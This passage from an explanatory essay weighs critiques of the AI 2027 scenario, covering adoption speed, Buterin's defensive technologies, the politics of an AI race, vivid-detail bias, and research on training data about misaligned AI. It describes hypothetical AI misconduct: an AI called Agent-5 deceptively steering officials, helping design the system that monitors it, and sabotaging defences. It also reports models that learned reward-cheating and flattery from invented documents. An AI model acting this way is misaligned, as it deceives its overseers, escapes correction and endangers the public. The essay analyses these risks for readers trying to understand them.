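Their argument is strong against the special economic zones in *AI 2027*, which need land, factories, permits and workers, and so would probably develop slowly. It is weaker against the scenario's AI adviser, which is much easier to adopt. An official can open a chatbot on her own computer without asking anyone to reorganise her department, and the Pentagon offered one to about three million people at once. Officials could therefore come to depend on an AI's advice long before the economy had changed much, although the AI would then lack the robots it needs in the scenario.

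Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that human brains evolved on the savanna, where nothing pushed them to be as good as possible at forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point. They don't think biology sets the limits of human ability, because people can use tools, including AI, and improve with them.

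The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues count somewhat against the prediction. The AI raised three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, and giving money away is against a person's narrow financial interest. But nobody could give more than £1, and the canvassers worked without AI, so the study didn't test the human-AI teams that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The scenario in *AI 2027* doesn't depend on the prediction being wrong, because Agent-5 mostly encourages officials to do what they already want.

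The deeper disagreement is about whether people can keep AIs under control without first giving them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is possible and doesn't look especially hard. The *AI 2027* team agrees about weaker AIs but expects such control to fail as AIs become superhuman. In the scenario's race ending, Agent-5 helps design the system that monitors it.

The two sides still agreed on a lot. At a workshop in July 2025, some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They later wrote in Asterisk that they all thought AGI able to do virtually everything a top human can do would probably not arrive before 2029. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of that year.

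By November 2026 the *AI 2027* team had become much less confident of the first point. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in their guide that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expected slow effects even if AI improved quickly. But they had also written that they were more likely to be wrong if AI repeatedly improved itself without human help. METR's findings at Anthropic make that condition easier to imagine but don't meet it, since most of AI's contribution still came from people using it as an assistant.

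### Whether defenders would benefit too

Vitalik Buterin (2025) expects slower progress than the scenario predicts, but *My response to AI 2027* sets the dates aside and argues that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thought that people with such medicine would also have much better protection from the biological weapons that kill them a year later.

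For example, he suggested that cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate testing and quarantine by three, and stronger immune systems by one and a half. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Dividing that by 18 gives one or fewer, so the outbreak would stop growing. The factor of three from quarantine, however, requires people to know they are infected, and in *AI 2027* the disease spreads silently until the AI triggers it. Without quarantine the reduction is only sixfold, and each person would still infect two or three others. Buterin therefore also wants sensors that can detect viruses nobody has seen before.

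He argued that a high chance of even partly failing might deter an AI from attacking if it was already powerful and had a lot to lose, though he didn't claim that people would easily win such a war. Similarly, he argued that an AI that finds flaws in software gives hackers an advantage at first, but if everybody has one, developers can find the flaws before they release the program.

Kokotajlo replied, as he had about loyal AI advisers, that nobody in the race ending has a trustworthy superintelligence to build these defences. OpenBrain's AIs would develop them and could sabotage them. A trustworthy rival AI that was six months behind might still lose. Tom Davidson thought a six-month gap would matter less, since any AI would need years to build physical infrastructure. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted defences would arrive in time by themselves. He asked why nobody had already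 built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, with one page on the defences people could start building now, one on where events would diverge, and up to three on what happened next. He expected Buterin to find this difficult, but accepted that real events would probably be messier than a single clean attack, perhaps more like a war. He also agreed that building one dominant AI and hoping it was trustworthy should not be the only plan.

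Kokotajlo thinks humanity would be in serious trouble once a deceptive superintelligence had the trust of its company and government, whichever weapon it chose. Buterin's defences therefore depend on whether an AI is already steering the government, because governments write building standards, buy sensors and declare emergencies. If an AI already steered those decisions in 2028, the technology to stop a plague in 2030 might exist but not be installed.

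Buterin partly anticipated this. He wrote that the defences would work only if local authorities ran physical security and were not all controlled by the same AI. He thinks governments could still either get lazy and all rely on Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armies and police forces, or choose locally developed and open-source tools.

### What critics said about the politics

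Even Buterin wrote more about biology and hacking than about how an AI would win over a government, and he observed that most other critics focused on the speed of AI progress. Marcus mentioned the political scenes mainly as a literary trick, complaining that readers who want to know how Agent-3 works learn instead that the President has seen it in a briefing. That is a fair criticism of the technical explanation, but it does not bear on whether a president would behave as the story describes.

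The critics who discussed politics mostly disputed the scenario's portrayal of a race between America and China. Sergey, in *LessDoom*, objected that the scenario assumes the two countries can't cooperate and that China wants to race. He thought Chinese leaders seemed more worried about AI than American ones, and pointed out that Xi Jinping had spoken about the threat AI poses to human survival. Marcus wrote that *AI 2027* never considers working with China, and proposed a joint international laboratory for safe AI, modelled on the physics centre CERN.

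These critics underestimate how much diplomacy there is in the story, where China offers a treaty and the American President rejects it. They could reasonably doubt that he would reject it when most Americans wanted to negotiate.

The joint statement in Asterisk comes closest to addressing co-option. Both teams agreed that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decision-making. The *AI 2027* team added that it might make sense to hand over some important decisions later, after rigorous proof that the AIs were safe.

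This rule would not have stopped Agent-5, which never needs formal control of the government. A government could follow the rule exactly while every minister did what the same AI advised. The statement also recommends caution in trusting AI systems, which is more relevant, but it doesn't explain how officials could tell when they trusted one too much.

### Vivid detail

Marcus compared *AI 2027* to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judged a detailed description of a woman called Linda more likely than a vaguer one that included it. Kahneman and Tversky found a similar effect in political forecasts. In 1982 they asked some professional analysts at a forecasting conference how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union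 would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first, although the second event couldn't happen without the first. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made it seem more likely.

*AI 2027* gives reasons of this kind throughout, so its readers could easily make the same mistake. Some misunderstood its date. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note about what 2027 meant, "to prevent misunderstandings". When the project moved its forecasts to later dates, news outlets ran headlines saying that an expert had delayed the destruction of humanity, although he had never set a date for it.

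The AI 2027 team defends its detailed scenario by arguing that vague claims about the future are frustrating and hard to check. It compares writing the scenario to the American military rehearsing a war over Taiwan, which is useful even though a real war wouldn't follow the script. The team also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Competing scenarios could correct the bias that one vivid story creates, because readers would see several detailed futures that can't all be true.

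Scenario writing works only if people with different views do it. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the *AI 2027* team keeps asking them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. They decline to answer with a scenario because they think such forecasts make sense only to people who already share the team's view of AI. This fits their belief that politics and institutions could send the future in very different directions. But if they are right and don't write scenarios, readers will find many memorable stories about a sudden takeover and hardly any about slow, ordinary change.

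### Encouraging a race

Marcus thinks *AI 2027* may speed up the race it was meant to slow down. He argues that telling investors AGI is close helps companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money, and that the scenario gives hawks in Washington and Beijing a frightening story about the other side. He also worries that it encourages short-term measures such as export controls over long-term research into safer kinds of AI.

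The second concern has a precedent. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in favour of the Soviet Union. The United States was ahead, but the warnings helped justify a large buildup. A leader who read *AI 2027* could similarly remember that DeepCent was only two months behind and conclude that America must move faster.

Vance knew the *AI 2027* story when he gave his interview, and still worried most about how China would respond to a pause. This doesn't show that the story caused the worry, since he already had similar priorities. Companies were also raising enormous sums before April 2025. One interview is far from enough to establish that *AI 2027* sped up the race, and the calls for a slowdown by several company leaders in September 2026 are no better evidence that it helped.

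*AI 2027* rejects the suggestion that it is meant to encourage a race. Its footnote, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *se gyges response to ai 2027*, says that the scenario is not an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" Industriemagazin reports that when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, a refusal he said could have cost him about $2 million in shares. The critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that leaving OpenAI proves Kokotajlo seriously disagreed with the company on at least one point, but that he could still share most of its assumptions.

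AI 2027 may not have the effect its writers intended. Its plot is a better defence than their intentions, because the country that wins the race loses everything. But a politician who hears only a summary may forget that ending and remember only the rivalry with China.

### Stories as training data

Real AIs might also learn to scheme from stories about scheming AIs, as HQU, the AI in Gwern's story, does from a web page about Clippy. The internet text that companies train AIs on probably now includes *AI 2027* and many discussions of it.

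In early 2025, a team at Anthropic tested the idea in controlled experiments by training models on invented documents claiming that the company's AI, Claude, often cheats to get a higher reward. The documents discussed this behaviour but contained no demonstrations of it. The models became more likely to flatter users and, in some cases, to behave in other ways that fitted the description. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the most serious behaviour but not all of the documents' influence.

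In the 2026 paper *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding documents about misaligned AIs made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

The models in these studies were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers added large numbers of documents on one subject. A single scenario is a tiny part of a normal training set, which already contains decades of science fiction about murderous machines. The studies are therefore good evidence that large quantities of such writing can influence an AI, but much weaker evidence that *AI 2027* has done so.

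They also suggest that companies remove scenarios like this from their training data, or add more examples of AIs that behave well under pressure, so that nobody has to stop publishing them. Filtering is hard because news articles, reviews and forum posts repeat the plot. It could also leave a model knowing less about a danger that its users want to discuss. But companies control what they train on, and officials and voters need to hear about this kind of takeover before they can prepare for it.
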